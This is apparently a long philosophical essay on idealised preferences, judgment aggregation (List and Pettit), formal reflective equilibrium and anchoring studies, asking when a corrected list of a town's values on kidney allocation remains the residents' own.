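Sobel replies that idealisation does track independent facts, but these are facts about the options, not about their value. To find out which ice cream somebody likes best, a careful tester makes sure that the taster is equally hungry for each flavour, has her clean her palate between them, and varies the order. The tester might also run the test blind, so that nobody can steer the result. These precautions make sure that the taster is reacting to the ice cream and not to some other taste in her mouth. They don't assume that she has a correct favourite apart from her reactions.

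Sobel argues that a desire based on a false picture of something is not really a desire for that thing as it is. A woman who longs to marry her sweetheart, but has a false picture of what that would be like, wants a marriage she could not have. Informed desires are "more genuinely for their object", so someone who bases value on desires has a reason to prefer them.

This is a good argument for correcting Helen's understanding of what the policy would do, including how long dependent drinkers' transplants last and who would wait longer. It gives much less support to other improvements, such as making her calmer, more impartial or more consistent, because these would not necessarily help her understand the policy better. A theorist who wants to add those conditions needs another argument for them. Sobel also accepts that basing value on desire is much more contentious outside matters of taste.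 Martin could know exactly what the policy would do to every patient and still wonder how much blame should count.

The blind tasting does suggest a useful precaution. The council could fix its conditions before finding out what residents would want under them, so that it can't pick conditions that lead to the policy it already prefers.

Sobel also disputes Enoch's presumption that someone who bases value on desires should favour actual desires unless there is a special reason not to. Enoch thought that only actual desires could tie a person's good closely enough to her. But newcomers to a town happily ask people with similar tastes where to eat, and do not feel that the wants they would form after trying the food are somebody else's. This matters because Enoch allowed that, without the presumption, better verdicts would be reason enough to idealise.

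Enoch still maintains in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* that people who reduce value to our responses rarely count all of our actual responses, and must explain why they privilege some of them. The 2005 paper had already raised the same challenge for philosophers who count only *intrinsic* desires, which are desires for things for their own sake.

One can also ask Sobel why a desire's accuracy should give it authority when its strength or age does not. Sobel can answer that a desire is a response to something, and that any response is better for responding to what is actually there. That seems a fair reason to rank informed desires above uninformed ones, but it gives no reason to think that desires make anything valuable, and Sobel doesn't claim that it does.

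### Jurjako's comparison with colour

Jurjako defends idealisation without relying on what an option would be like. He gives two arguments that a fact is a reason for a person to do something if it would dispose them to do it when they are rational.

One defence of idealising accepts that people ordinarily think of reasons as independent of anybody's responses, but argues that they should change their minds. Some philosophers think people have had to do this with colour. The science of vision may favour the view that being green is partly a matter of looking green to ordinary viewers in normal light, even though grass seems to be green whether or not anyone is looking. On this view, there is no further greenness that normal light reveals, but specifying normal light is still not ad hoc, because it allows a green coat to look black at dusk without being black.

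The other route is to deny that ordinary thinking presupposes independent reasons. Jurjako cites studies in which people's moral judgments often do not clearly presuppose them. On either route, idealising is meant to separate how things seem to a person from how they are, so that she can be wrong about her own reasons.

In *Why Endorse Response-Dependent Theories?*, Sun (2026) has doubts about both routes. People may need the idea of a moral reason in order to say that some things matter whatever anybody wants. If so, a revised idea that drops this would lose its point. The studies are also hard to interpret. Researchers often ask participants whether two people who disagree about a moral issue could both be correct. A participant who says yes may mean only that the act is permissible in some situations and wrong in others, which nobody disputes.

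Jurjako answers that he can accept a neutral reading of the studies because he used them only to undermine Enoch's claim that ordinary talk about reasons presupposes independent reasons. His reply keeps the second route open, but studies read this way give no reason to take it.

If Jurjako is right, the need to distinguish appearance from reality would justify some idealisation, but it would not establish which kind the council should use. For example, if Helen's reasons depended on what she would want after a good night's sleep, she could also be wrong about them this evening. People agree well enough about what counts as normal light for judging colours, but not about the normal conditions for judging who should get a kidney.

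### Experiences that do not fit into one life

Full-information theories assume that one person could have all the relevant information at once. Connie Rosati doubted this in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), as did several other philosophers around the same time. Sobel recalls his own example from 1994, in which an idealised adviser compares all the first kisses a person might have had. She would need to know what each would be like, but after the first few, she can no longer experience a kiss as someone who has never been kissed.

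Helen's adviser would have a similar difficulty. She would need to know how it feels to be addicted, and also how it feels to be a patient who has never touched alcohol and misses out on a kidney because it goes to a drinker. Once she has lived through addiction, she may remember what she used to think of drinkers, but she can no longer react to them as someone who has never been addicted would.

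A theorist might let the adviser live each life in turn, with no memory of the others, and then give her all the memories back. Her comparison of the lives would still depend on her character, which would have been shaped by the lives she had lived and by recovering the memories. Someone with a different character might rank the same lives differently.

Lewis's condition is less demanding because it requires people to imagine the experiences accurately, not to have them. The council's question is also narrower than the question of how to live. Helen could learn a great deal from an afternoon with a recovering alcoholic and another with someone on the waiting list. The objection therefore doesn't count against better-informed preferences, but it undermines the idea that they all approach one completely informed standpoint. Sobel counts it among several serious problems for informed-desire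 accounts of well-being, though he still considers those accounts the most plausible available.

### Procedures that lead to different answers

Even if one person could have all the relevant experiences, their order might affect her final preferences. Suppose Helen first spends a month with the families of recovering alcoholics and then studies transplant survival. She may think that treating everyone alike is well worth a few extra failed transplants. If she first studies the survival figures and meets the parents of a young man who died waiting, she may feel that the alcoholics' families are asking for a favour, even though she ends up with the same information in both cases.

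In that case, f is not a function of A and C until the theorist includes the order in C. The theorist then has to choose an order and decide how long Helen should reflect, whom she should argue with, and how far a neat principle should outweigh her reactions to particular cases. Even some philosophers who are drawn to idealisation doubt that there is a neutral way to make these choices.

Facts such as survival figures do not seem to settle how Helen should weigh how long a transplant will last against a patient's responsibility. The theorist also cannot simply borrow the standards of good reasoning used in science. Scientists may prefer simple theories because simple theories have tended to be true, but if Helen's responses constitute what is valuable for her, there is no independent truth for a simple principle to match.

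The theorist could ask Helen which procedure she trusts. But she may be torn about that too, or may trust a procedure only because she hasn't seen where it leads. If she learned that it would make her stop caring about fairness, she might reasonably reject it. If the theorist followed her choice of procedure anyway, he would be giving her opinions about methods more authority than her opinions about kidneys, and it is not obvious why they should have more.

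Asking which procedure Helen would choose if she were idealised is no better, because the theorist would already need a procedure for idealising her to find out. It is also not enough to require that the resulting Helen approve of the procedure that produced her. A cult that turned her into a fanatic would pass this test, since she would be grateful to it.

Perhaps all sensible procedures would lead Helen to the same answer, though nobody can check. The council could also learn something from procedures that only partly agree. Suppose five of them would lead her to favour penalties of 0, 0, 1, 2 and 2 points on a ten-point priority scale. None would lead her to favour a penalty of 10, so the council has good reason to say that Helen would not want to put drinkers at the bottom of the list. But it has no single idealised answer to report between 0 and 2. The average is 1, but adding another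 procedure that leads to 2 would raise it, just as an average over loosely equivalent wordings depends on how many of each kind the pollster includes.

Within that range, Helen may simply have to decide. She could take small steps, such as a better briefing and then a longer discussion, and approve each one before taking it. Different steps could still lead her to different views, but she could see how her views were changing and stop.

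### The rational agent inside

Economists have had a similar dispute. Their standard theory assumes that people have consistent preferences that do not vary with context, but framing experiments cast doubt on this. A common response is to treat the inconsistencies as mistakes and reconstruct what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this response relies on a strange picture of human beings, in which each person contains a rational agent with consistent preferences, inside a psychological shell that distorts how those preferences are expressed.

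Infante and colleagues find this picture psychologically and philosophically problematic. They see no psychological basis for attributing purified preferences to people, and little evidence about what those preferences would be. They think policy should make it easier for people to choose, rather than aim to satisfy preferences that economists have reconstructed for them.

Suppose Helen says yes when the question mentions self-inflicted damage and no when it mentions addiction. An economist who wants to purify Helen's preferences needs to say which answer contains an error. But if each wording only brought a different one of her values to mind, she may not have made an error of reasoning. Correcting her logic would then leave her with both values and no settled way of weighing them. Dietrich and colleagues similarly concluded that Savage may have been forming a preference, rather than uncovering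 one, when he revised his choice.

Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends the idea behind purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. Beck argues that structural rationality can explain the idea without assuming an inner agent. For example, an adviser can tell Helen that two of her judgments conflict and that she ought to resolve the conflict, without supposing that some hidden part of her has already resolved it.

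This seems right about the standard, but the standard does not determine which consistent preference Helen has. There may be no fact about that until she chooses how to resolve the conflict.

### Correcting a plain mistake

Many useful corrections do not require Helen to have consistent preferences, hidden or otherwise. Bernard Williams described someone who wants a gin and tonic and is about to drink from a glass that, unknown to her, contains petrol. An onlooker needs to know only what she wants, what she believes and what is in the glass to see that she is making a mistake, even if her other preferences are inconsistent.

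Suppose Helen had told the interviewer that drinkers should rank lower only if their transplants fail at least twice as often, and that she believed they did. The council could point out that Gueye and colleagues put the ratio at about 1.4 for patients with a history of alcohol dependency. If she accepts that figure, her own condition implies that drinkers should not rank lower. The council would still leave her to decide how much failure rates should matter and whether to treat smokers the same way.

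The figure of 1.4 would correct her belief, but it would not settle her answer if she never named a threshold or if she also said yes because she thinks drinkers are to blame. The figure may also not apply to heavy drinkers who are not dependent on alcohol.

Corrections of this kind may not need idealised desires. Regan Reitsma, a critic whom Jurjako answers, argues that the drinker's actual desire for gin, together with the facts about how to satisfy it, explains why she should not drink what is in the glass. Jurjako thinks that asking what is advisable for her already brings in a better-informed point of view, so the two accounts are more similar than they seem. On both accounts, she should not drink the petrol. Enoch could still ask why her desire for gin counts for more than her desire to drink what is in the glass. A natural answer is that she wants the contents of the glass only because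 she thinks they are gin, so her own attitudes already give priority to the desire for gin.

Information can also change what a person wants for its own sake, rather than just correct a mistake. In Reitsma's version of the case, the drinker thinks about dishonest waiters and becomes so frightened that she never wants to drink in a bar again. It would be odd to infer that she has no reason to enjoy a gin tonight. Jurjako replies that an adviser can work from her current desires without making her think about what frightens her.

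The council could follow the same rule by telling Helen the failure rate without making her watch a film about patients who died waiting for a kidney. The film might change her mind, and for good reasons. But the council could not then say it had only corrected a factual error, and it would have to ask her whether she stands by her new answer.

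## Making a community's answers consistent

Even if a town council corrected every resident's errors of fact and logic, the town's combined answers could still contradict one another.

Imagine that the council asks 100 residents about one heavy drinker who needs a kidney. They judge three claims:

- **p:** This patient caused his own illness.
- **q:** Patients who cause their own illness should rank lower.
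- **r:** This patient should rank lower.

Everyone agrees that r is true exactly when p and q are both true, so nobody wants him to rank lower for any other reason, such as his prognosis.

| Residents | p | q | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 33 | Yes | No | No |
| 33 | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes (67)** | **Yes (67)** | **No (66)** |

Even if every resident's answers are consistent, one majority can accept p, another can accept q, and a third can reject a claim that follows from p and q together. In that case, a developer who trained a model to give the majority's answer to each question would train it to contradict itself.

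### People who contradict themselves and totals that do

A *consistency correction* is a change to a set of judgments that removes contradictions among them. When Helen's views about drinkers and smokers conflicted, she had a reason to change at least one view. The residents in the table have no such reason, because the contradiction appears only when the council counts their answers question by question.

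The council cannot tell from the totals which kind of contradiction it has. Suppose instead that 66 residents accept p and q but reject r, 32 accept only r, one accepts p and r but not q, and one accepts q and r but not p. The totals are again 67, 67 and 34, but now all 100 residents contradict themselves. The council has to keep each person's three answers together to tell the two towns apart. A developer who has only the published percentages for each question cannot distinguish them.

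If a resident's answers contradict each other, the council can point out the conflict and let the resident resolve it, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did with choices between lotteries. This may not change the result when only the community's totals conflict, because each resident's own answers are already consistent.

### Why another voting rule does not solve the problem

The trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that no rule for turning individual judgments into collective ones can meet three modest conditions and always give a rational result. The conditions are:

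- **Universal domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of individual judgments, provided each person's own judgments are rational.
- **Anonymity:** the result stays the same if any residents swap their judgments with one another.
- **Systematicity:** the collective verdict on a claim depends only on what people think of that claim, and it depends on this in the same way for every claim.

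A set of judgments is rational here if it includes each claim or its negation (complete), never includes both (consistent), and includes whatever follows from the claims in it (deductively closed). The theorem applies to any group of two or more people who judge at least two separate claims, such as p and q, along with the claim that both are true and the negation of that claim. In the council's example, r serves as the claim that both are true.

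The conditions conflict, for example, in a town of 101 residents where 50 accept all three claims, 49 reject all three, one accepts only p and one accepts only q. Then 51 residents accept p, 51 accept q and 51 reject r. Anonymity and systematicity together require the same verdict on any claims with equally many supporters, so the town must accept either all of p, q and "not r" or none of them. Accepting all of them is a contradiction. Accepting none also leads to a contradiction, because completeness then requires the town to accept "not p", "not q" and r. With 100 residents, an even split on p is enough, because p and "not p" then have equal support and the town would have to accept both or neither.

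This argument doesn't depend on majority voting, so it also applies to a rule that requires two-thirds support. The council has to give up one of the conditions or accept a result that is less than fully rational. For example, it could drop anonymity by letting its chair decide whenever the totals conflict. That would give the town a consistent position, but one chosen by the chair.

### Choosing which majority to overrule

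Most practical rules give up systematicity by treating some claims differently from others. Under a *premise-based* rule, the council decides p and q by majority vote and deduces r from them. The patient then ranks lower, although 66 residents think he should not. Under a *conclusion-based* rule, the council counts only the votes on r, so the patient keeps his place. But the council cannot explain that decision without rejecting p or q, each of which 67 residents accept.

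The premise-based rule lets the council give the patient a reason and apply it to the next patient too. But it can lead to a decision that everyone voting opposes. List and Pettit describe three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each thinks the sacrifice is worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each doubts a different one of these conditions, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But every condition has a majority of two to one, so under the premise-based rule they must give up the pay rise.

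People also disagree about which claims should count as premises, and one person's conclusion may be another's starting point, as List and Pettit point out. A resident may be less sure of either p or q than she is that this patient should not rank lower. She could then reasonably start from her judgement about the patient and infer that p or q is wrong.

A *distance-based* rule avoids choosing premises. The council looks at every consistent set of answers and picks the one that agrees with the most individual judgments, of which there are 300 (three from each resident). If the town accepts all three claims, it agrees with 67 judgments on p, 67 on q and 34 on r, or 168 in total. If it rejects p and r but keeps q, it agrees with 33 + 67 + 66 = 166. Now suppose that two of the residents who accepted everything change their minds, and that one of them now accepts only p and the other only q:

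| Collective answer | Groups of 34, 33 and 33 | Groups of 32, 34 and 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept all three claims | **168** | 164 |
| Reject p and r, accept q | 166 | **168** |
| Reject q and r, accept p | 166 | **168** |
| Reject all three claims | 132 | 136 |

Two residents have reversed the decision about the patient. The new result is also a tie, so the council would know that he should not rank lower. It would not know whether this is because he did not cause his illness or because causing it does not matter.

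Any two of the three positions that residents hold differ on exactly two claims, so each position's score depends only on how many people hold it (100 plus twice that number). In this example, choosing the closest consistent answer therefore means choosing the largest group's position, even if that group has only 34 members. Participants in the repeated kidney surveys changed their answers far too often for this to be a reliable way to decide.

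The council must also decide whether to count every judgment equally. It might count judgments about r twice, since r is the claim that affects the patient. In the original town, accepting everything would then score 202 and rejecting p and r would score 232, so the patient would keep his place even though nobody had changed their mind.

Requiring a larger majority does not make the outcome more secure either. List and Pettit report that, for three claims, the town's verdicts can never contradict one another if each needs more than two-thirds of the residents behind it, though some claims may get no verdict. In the original town, p and q are accepted with 67 votes each, just enough, but the 66 votes against r fall short. The council would have no verdict on r unless it deduced one from p and q, and then it would accept a claim that 66 residents reject. After two residents change their minds,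 the 68 votes against r are enough to reject it, while p and q fall short with 66 each.

In this example, p is largely a question of fact, so the council could do better than any of these rules by asking doctors what caused the patient's illness instead of having residents vote on it. If the doctors convinced everyone that he caused it, the 33 people who had accepted only q would accept all three claims, and 67 residents would want him to rank lower. If they convinced everyone that he did not, none would want this. Either way, the contradiction would disappear without any resident giving up a value. This may not work in practice, since Gueye and colleagues call alcohol's causal role in kidney disease controversial, and residents could disagree about whether someone with an addiction "caused" their illness. But the council should at least find out how much of the conflict comes from disagreement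 about facts before it overrules anyone's values.

### Reflective equilibrium as a calculation

These rules all take residents' judgments as they are. The council could instead ask residents to adjust their judgments and principles until they fit together, using Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium. Critics have long complained that this method is too vague to guide anyone. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, responded with a model of it that a computer can run.

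In the model, a person has a set of *commitments*, which are the claims she currently accepts, and a *theory*, which is a consistent set of principles. She tries to do well on three things:

- **Account (A):** her theory implies her commitments and nothing else.
- **Systematicity (S):** her theory uses few principles to imply many claims.
- **Faithfulness (F):** she keeps the commitments she started with.

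Each gets a score of up to 1, and her overall score is

Z = αA × A + αS × S + αF × F,

where the three α's are weights that add up to 1. She starts by choosing the theory that gives the highest score with her present commitments. Then she chooses the commitments that give the highest score with that theory, and she repeats the two steps until nothing changes.

A small example shows how much depends on the weights. Suppose Helen starts with two commitments, that drinkers should rank lower and that smokers should not. She considers two principles. "Fault always counts" implies that both groups should rank lower, and "fault never counts" implies that neither should. With these four claims, the model's formulas give the following scores:

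| What Helen does | A | S | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopts "fault always counts" and decides that smokers should rank lower too | 1 | 1 | 15/16 |
| Keeps both judgments and treats them as two separate principles | 1 | 15/16 | 1 |
| Adopts "fault always counts" but still makes an exception for smokers | 15/16 | 1 | 1 |

Each option loses a sixteenth on one of the three scores, so the best option is the one that loses on the score with the smallest weight. If that score is faithfulness, Helen should change a judgment. If it is systematicity, she should accept a less tidy theory, and if it is account, she should live with an exception that her theory cannot explain. Even when she should change a judgment, the weights don't determine which one, because adopting "fault never counts" and sparing the drinkers gets the same score as penalising the smokers.

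Beisbart and colleagues ran the model on a set of seven claims and their negations, giving faithfulness a weight of only 0.10. Starting from 500 random sets of commitments, the step-by-step procedure reached the highest available score in 95% of cases. In three-quarters of those, the final theory implied all of the person's commitments and nothing else. When they instead varied the weights at random, using four fixed sets of starting commitments, the figures were 88% and 65%. So the procedure usually works well by the model's own standard, which depends on the weights.

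Some critics say that reflective equilibrium is too conservative because people end up close to where they began. In Beisbart and colleagues' model, how close they end up depends on the weight given to faithfulness, and the researchers use this to explain why this old dispute has made so little progress. They list several ways to set the weights, including leaving them to the person, but do not choose among them. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, tested four versions of the model much more widely. They found that its behaviour depends crucially on the weights and on the number of claims, and they drew no general conclusion about how well any version performs.

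The commitments people start with also affect where they end up. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, simulated pairs of people who faced the same claims and used the same weights but started with different commitments. He looked only at end states that had the highest possible score and a theory that matched the commitments exactly. Of the starting points that led to any such state, about 77% led to just one. But when both members of a pair had a single end state, they reached the same one in only 27% of cases.

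The procedure brought people closer together. Of the pairs that Freivogel compared, 7% began with commitments that could all be true together, and 31% ended with them. In another set of simulations, he tried every possible starting point for 30 randomly generated sets of claims. Typically, about 870 starting points led to only 22 end states. That is far from "anything goes", although for every claim, some people ended up accepting it and others rejecting it.

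These simulated people never talk to one another, and their claims are random symbols rather than views about kidneys, so the percentages are not forecasts for a real town. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) got a similar result with their own model in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*. Even when they guaranteed that every individual reached an equilibrium, a community rarely settled on a small number of equilibria.

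If the council helped all 100 residents reach reflective equilibrium, they would therefore probably hold fewer positions than before, but still several. The council would then have to combine these positions, and the same contradiction could reappear in the totals, because the residents who judged p, q and r were each already consistent.

### Consistent answers with an arbitrary starting point

Staying faithful to a person's starting commitments is worthwhile only if those commitments reflect what she values. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) gives a reason to doubt that they do. The researchers showed 55 business students six products and asked whether they would buy each one for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, an identification number unrelated to the products. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing that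 they might have to buy something. For a cordless keyboard, students whose digits were in the top fifth offered $56 on average, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16.

The students' answers were nevertheless orderly. More than 95% of them valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball and the highly rated wine above the ordinary one. Someone who saw only one student's prices would have found nothing wrong with them.

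The students might not have known what the products were worth. To rule this out, the researchers played 132 people an unpleasant noise and asked how much money they would need to hear it again. People who had first considered a payment of 10 cents asked for 40 cents on average, while those who had considered 50 cents asked for 60. Both groups wanted more money for longer noises, in much the same proportions. The two groups' prices did not converge over nine rounds.

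Bidding against other participants did not help either. In groups of six to eight, the bids within each group became more alike, but groups that had started from different numbers stayed far apart. The researchers think people give a partly arbitrary first answer and then make later answers consistent with it.

The same could happen if the council asked residents to set penalties on a ten-point priority scale. Suppose an interviewer asks Helen whether 2 points would be right for a heavy drinker, and asks her neighbour whether 8 would. Helen settles on 2 points for drinkers and 1 for smokers, and her neighbour on 8 and 4. Both treat drinking as twice as serious as smoking, and neither has contradicted herself. Correcting for consistency would leave both sets of answers unchanged, even if the interviewer's first question caused the whole difference between them.

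These experiments don't show that all consistent answers are arbitrary. They concerned prices, and people may hold firmer views about who deserves a kidney. The arbitrary numbers also had much less influence on how people ranked things. In one experiment, the numbers changed the payment people wanted for hearing the noise but had no detectable effect on where they ranked it among other annoyances, such as missing a bus. The council could therefore trust Helen's ranking of drinking as worse than smoking more than her figure of 2 points. But a ranking of bad habits will not be enough if the council wants to weigh a patient's drinking against his age or chances of survival.

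### When people reorganise their own answers

A council that does not want to choose a correction can let residents talk and see whether the conflict goes away. Farrar and colleagues found that discussing revenue sharing in New Haven brought participants' rankings closer to single-peaked, meaning that more of the rankings fitted one shared ordering of the options.

In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) looked for the same effect on 13 issues in nine deliberative polls, including the two from New Haven. For each issue, they found the ordering of the options that fitted the most participants and measured the share it fitted before and after the event. On average, the share rose by 10 percentage points. It rose by 14 points on the seven issues that had received little public attention, such as electricity policy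 in Texas, and by 12 on the three that had received somewhat more. It did not rise on the three prominent issues, which included the future of the British monarchy.

Participants achieved this without generally agreeing more on their first choices. List and colleagues also calculated an index of agreement, the chance that two randomly drawn participants have the same first choice. It rose on only four of the 13 issues and fell slightly on average. In one of the Texas polls, the most popular energy policy was the first choice of 72% of those who named one before the event and 35% afterwards. Over the same period, the share of participants whose rankings fitted a common ordering rose from 37% to 50%, so they had a clearer shared idea of what the choice was about even though they disagreed more about what to do.

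List and colleagues think that participants often work out such an ordering for themselves. While discussing energy, for example, they may realise that the cheap options are dirty and the clean ones expensive, and start to rank the options by their balance of cost and pollution. People could instead copy the rankings of politicians they like. To check this, the researchers divided participants by how many factual questions they answered correctly at the end. The share that fitted a common ordering rose by 15 points among the better informed and by 5 among the rest, which suggests that learning played a part. This evidence isn't conclusive, because people who do well on factual questions may be better at organising their views for other reasons.

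Discussion can also have the opposite effect. On the three prominent issues, the less informed participants moved away from a common ordering by about 11 points on average, which hid an 8-point move towards one among the better informed. Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, simulated rational deliberation and found that it tended to make group preferences irrational when participants were strongly biased towards their own opinions. If the council's residents have firm views about drinkers, a weekend of discussion might not make their rankings easier to combine.

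These studies concern rankings of policies, whereas p, q and r are logically connected claims. List and Pettit describe a similar condition for claims, which requires people, rather than policies, to fit along a line. For each claim, everyone who accepts it must be on one side and everyone who rejects it on the other. If an odd number of people can be ordered this way, the majority's answers always match those of the person in the middle, so they are as consistent as that person's.

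The residents in the council's example cannot line up. Each of the three groups is alone in its opinion on one claim, so each would have to stand at an end of the line, and a line has only two ends. But the council can get a consistent result without everyone lining up. If discussion persuaded 17 of the 33 residents who accept only p to accept q as well, 51 residents would accept all three claims, and the majorities would no longer conflict. The patient would then rank lower because 17 people had changed their minds. The premise-based rule would also rank him lower, but against the wishes of 66 residents.

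## When idealised values are still the community's own

Suppose 60% of a town's residents say in a telephone survey that heavy drinkers should rank lower in the queue for kidneys. A statistician then corrects the factual errors in the town's answers, removes the contradictions and gives the council a new list of the town's values. Under this list, heavy drinkers should keep their place in the queue. If the council publishes the list as the town's own, some of the residents who wanted heavy drinkers to rank lower will question whose values it represents.

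If A is the town's answers and H is the corrected list, what must be true of A, H and the residents for H to be the residents' own? This is separate from whether H is good, since a wise stranger could write a better list than the town's and it would still be the stranger's. It is also separate from Enoch's challenge to explain why anyone should idealise at all, because H could belong to the town without deserving any authority over who gets a kidney.

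The council might use any of four criteria:

- **Closeness:** few of the town's answers change between A and H.
- **Continuity:** a series of steps leads from A to H, and residents accept each one.
- **Recognition:** residents who see H, and the reasons for it, endorse it.
- **Shared grounds:** H rests on considerations that residents already hold.

### A small change that matters too much

Suppose the council asked 50 questions and H differs from the majority's answers on only one, so H is 98% the same as A. The majority answered that nobody should be able to buy a higher place on the waiting list. This conflicted with their answers that the hospital should accept any gift that pays for more transplants, whatever the giver asks in return, and that people may spend their own money on their health however they like. The statistician dropped the ban because that removed both conflicts by changing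 one answer instead of two.

Many residents may regard the ban as sacred, meaning that they would not trade it for any amount of something else. To them, a list without the ban would not be their own, however much of the rest stayed the same. Closeness is misleading here because it counts every answer equally, regardless of how much each one matters to them.

The statistician could weight the answers. If the ban counted 60 times as much as each of the 49 other answers, a list that differed from A only in leaving out the ban would be just 45% the same as A (49/109). But a resident who holds something sacred won't trade it for any amount of anything else, so any finite weight misrepresents her view, and infinite weights can't settle a conflict between two sacred commitments.

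How close the two sets of answers are also depends on whether the statistician compares totals or each person's answers. If all 40 residents who said no to the question about drinkers switch to yes, and 40 of the 60 who said yes switch to no, the totals are still 60 yes and 40 no, even though 80 people have changed their minds.

A town's values can change a lot and still be its own. If 20 of the 50 answers rested on one false belief about how long transplants last, correcting it might reverse all 20, and residents might well say that the new answers are what they had wanted all along. A big gap between A and H is a reason to look closely at how it arose, but it doesn't show that the values in H aren't the town's.

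### Accepted steps to a place nobody would choose

Suppose the council raises the penalty for heavy drinkers half a point at a time, and asks Helen at each step whether another half point makes a real difference. Each time she says it doesn't. After 20 steps the penalty is ten points, which puts heavy drinkers at the bottom of the list. Helen would have refused that outright at the beginning.

In a group, the same thing can happen even if everybody is thinking clearly. Suppose three groups of equal size rank the current rule and three drafts of a new one:

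| Group | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draft 1 | Current rule | Draft 3 | Draft 2 |
| 2 | Draft 2 | Draft 1 | Current rule | Draft 3 |
| 3 | Current rule | Draft 3 | Draft 2 | Draft 1 |

Groups 1 and 2 vote to replace the current rule with draft 1. Groups 2 and 3 then replace draft 1 with draft 2, and groups 1 and 3 replace draft 2 with draft 3. Every step has a two-thirds majority, yet every resident prefers the current rule to draft 3.

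The council could require every resident to prefer each version to the one before. If their rankings were consistent, they would all then prefer the last version to the first, but in a town where people disagree, hardly any version would pass. It's easier to show residents the first and last versions side by side and ask about the whole change, which is a test of recognition.

Residents don't have to approve of every draft along the way either. They might reject draft 2 with contempt and then welcome draft 3, and draft 3 would be no less their own.

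### Endorsement and a good presenter

A popular doctor presents H at the town hall with a moving film, and 80% of the audience endorse it. But perhaps the same doctor could have used a different film to persuade 80% to endorse the opposite.

To check whether residents' own values affect the result, the council can randomly assign half of them to a presentation of H and the other half to an equally polished presentation of its opposite. If 80% endorse H and 25% endorse the opposite, the residents' values are affecting the result. If 80% endorse H and 78% endorse the opposite, the result mostly reflects the doctor's presentation. Nielsen and Rehbeck got a result of this second kind when they showed people the independence rule and its opposite.

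Political philosophers also discount some endorsements. In *Decolonization and Self-Determination*, Stilz (2015) holds that people's approval of their government carries no moral weight if they give it out of fear or indoctrination. Enoch, in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, proposes that a preference is not autonomous if an injustice helped cause it in the right way. On that account, Owen's view that drinkers like him should wait might not count as his own if he formed it because doctors had treated him unjustly for years.

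Persuasion is not always a fault, since a resident may still accept the doctor's argument after forgetting who made it. The reasons given for H must also be the ones that produced it. Revel and Pénigaud warn that language models readily generate plausible justifications for whatever anyone asks them about. If a model wrote H and then an attractive defence of it, residents might endorse a defence that had nothing to do with how the model chose H.

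So recognition needs a fair presentation, and someone has to decide what is fair. This is like choosing the conditions for an idealised preference, but easier, because the council only has to rule out particular faults, such as a one-sided film, rather than describe a perfect way of forming a view. It can test for some of these faults.

### A value that only some people hold

Suppose 80 residents think kidneys should go to the patients in whom they will last longest, and 20 think they should go to whoever has waited longest. The two values conflict in many cases, so the statistician deletes the less popular one. Everything left in H rests on a consideration that residents already hold, but H no longer includes the one held by 20 of them.

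A consideration could count as "shared" if some, most or all residents hold it. If one resident were enough, one person's eccentric view could supply the grounds for H, while requiring all residents to hold it would rule out almost everything. A more useful standard is whether each sizeable group's considerations still get some weight, even when others outweigh them.

The difference appears in close cases. Suppose two patients' transplants would each last ten years, and one patient has waited five years and the other one year. If H gives survival a weight of 0.8 and waiting time a weight of 0.2, the first patient gets the kidney. If H no longer includes waiting time, it gives no reason to favour either patient. Under the weighted version, the 20 residents will lose most disputes with the 80, but they can point to cases where their value determines who gets the kidney.

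Some methods protect minorities by design. Revel and Pénigaud describe *generative social choice*, in which a language model writes several statements to represent a group. If it writes five for 100 people, the list must not omit a statement that 20 of them all prefer to each of the five. This guarantee depends on the model predicting people's ratings correctly. The method protects a group of 20 by listing its view alongside the others, but the council eventually has to combine the views into one rule for allocating kidneys.

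Shared grounds are not enough to make a value someone's own, because the same considerations can support opposite values, as they did in Helen's case. Nor are they strictly necessary. A resident who hears for the first time what years of dialysis are like may start to care about something she had never considered, and that value is hers from then on, even though it was not among her original grounds.

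### Fitting a commitment and making a decision

These cases also show that the criteria can conflict. Correcting the false belief about transplants reverses 20 answers but keeps residents' own reasons. The three drafts pass the continuity test but fail the recognition test. 80% of residents might recognise a list that removes what the other 20% care about.

None of the four conditions is sufficient by itself, and counterexamples show that closeness, continuity and shared grounds aren't necessary either. Whether recognition is necessary depends on what "their own" means. In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, Enoch (2017) distinguishes two concerns that people confuse. *Non-alienation* is about whether others treat a person in line with her deep commitments, and *sovereignty* is about who has the last say.

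A doctor can respect an unconscious patient's deep religious objection to blood transfusions by asking what she would say if she were awake. The patient has made no decision, but the doctor's choice fits who she is. Sovereignty, by contrast, depends on what a person actually decides. Enoch imagines a daughter who refuses to pass her father the salt because she is worried about his health. No deep commitment of his is at stake, but it is his dinner, so what he would decide under better conditions doesn't matter.

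Respecting a person's sovereignty can conflict with being loyal to their deepest commitments. In another of Enoch's examples, a composer insists that an apparent mistake in her score is correct. Other people might change the note out of loyalty to her deepest musical commitments, but they couldn't claim to be respecting her sovereignty while she objected.

H could likewise fit the town's commitments before any resident has seen it. If residents later recognised H as their own, that would be good evidence of the fit, but the fit would not depend on it. The council still could not announce that the town had *adopted* H, because nobody had asked the residents.

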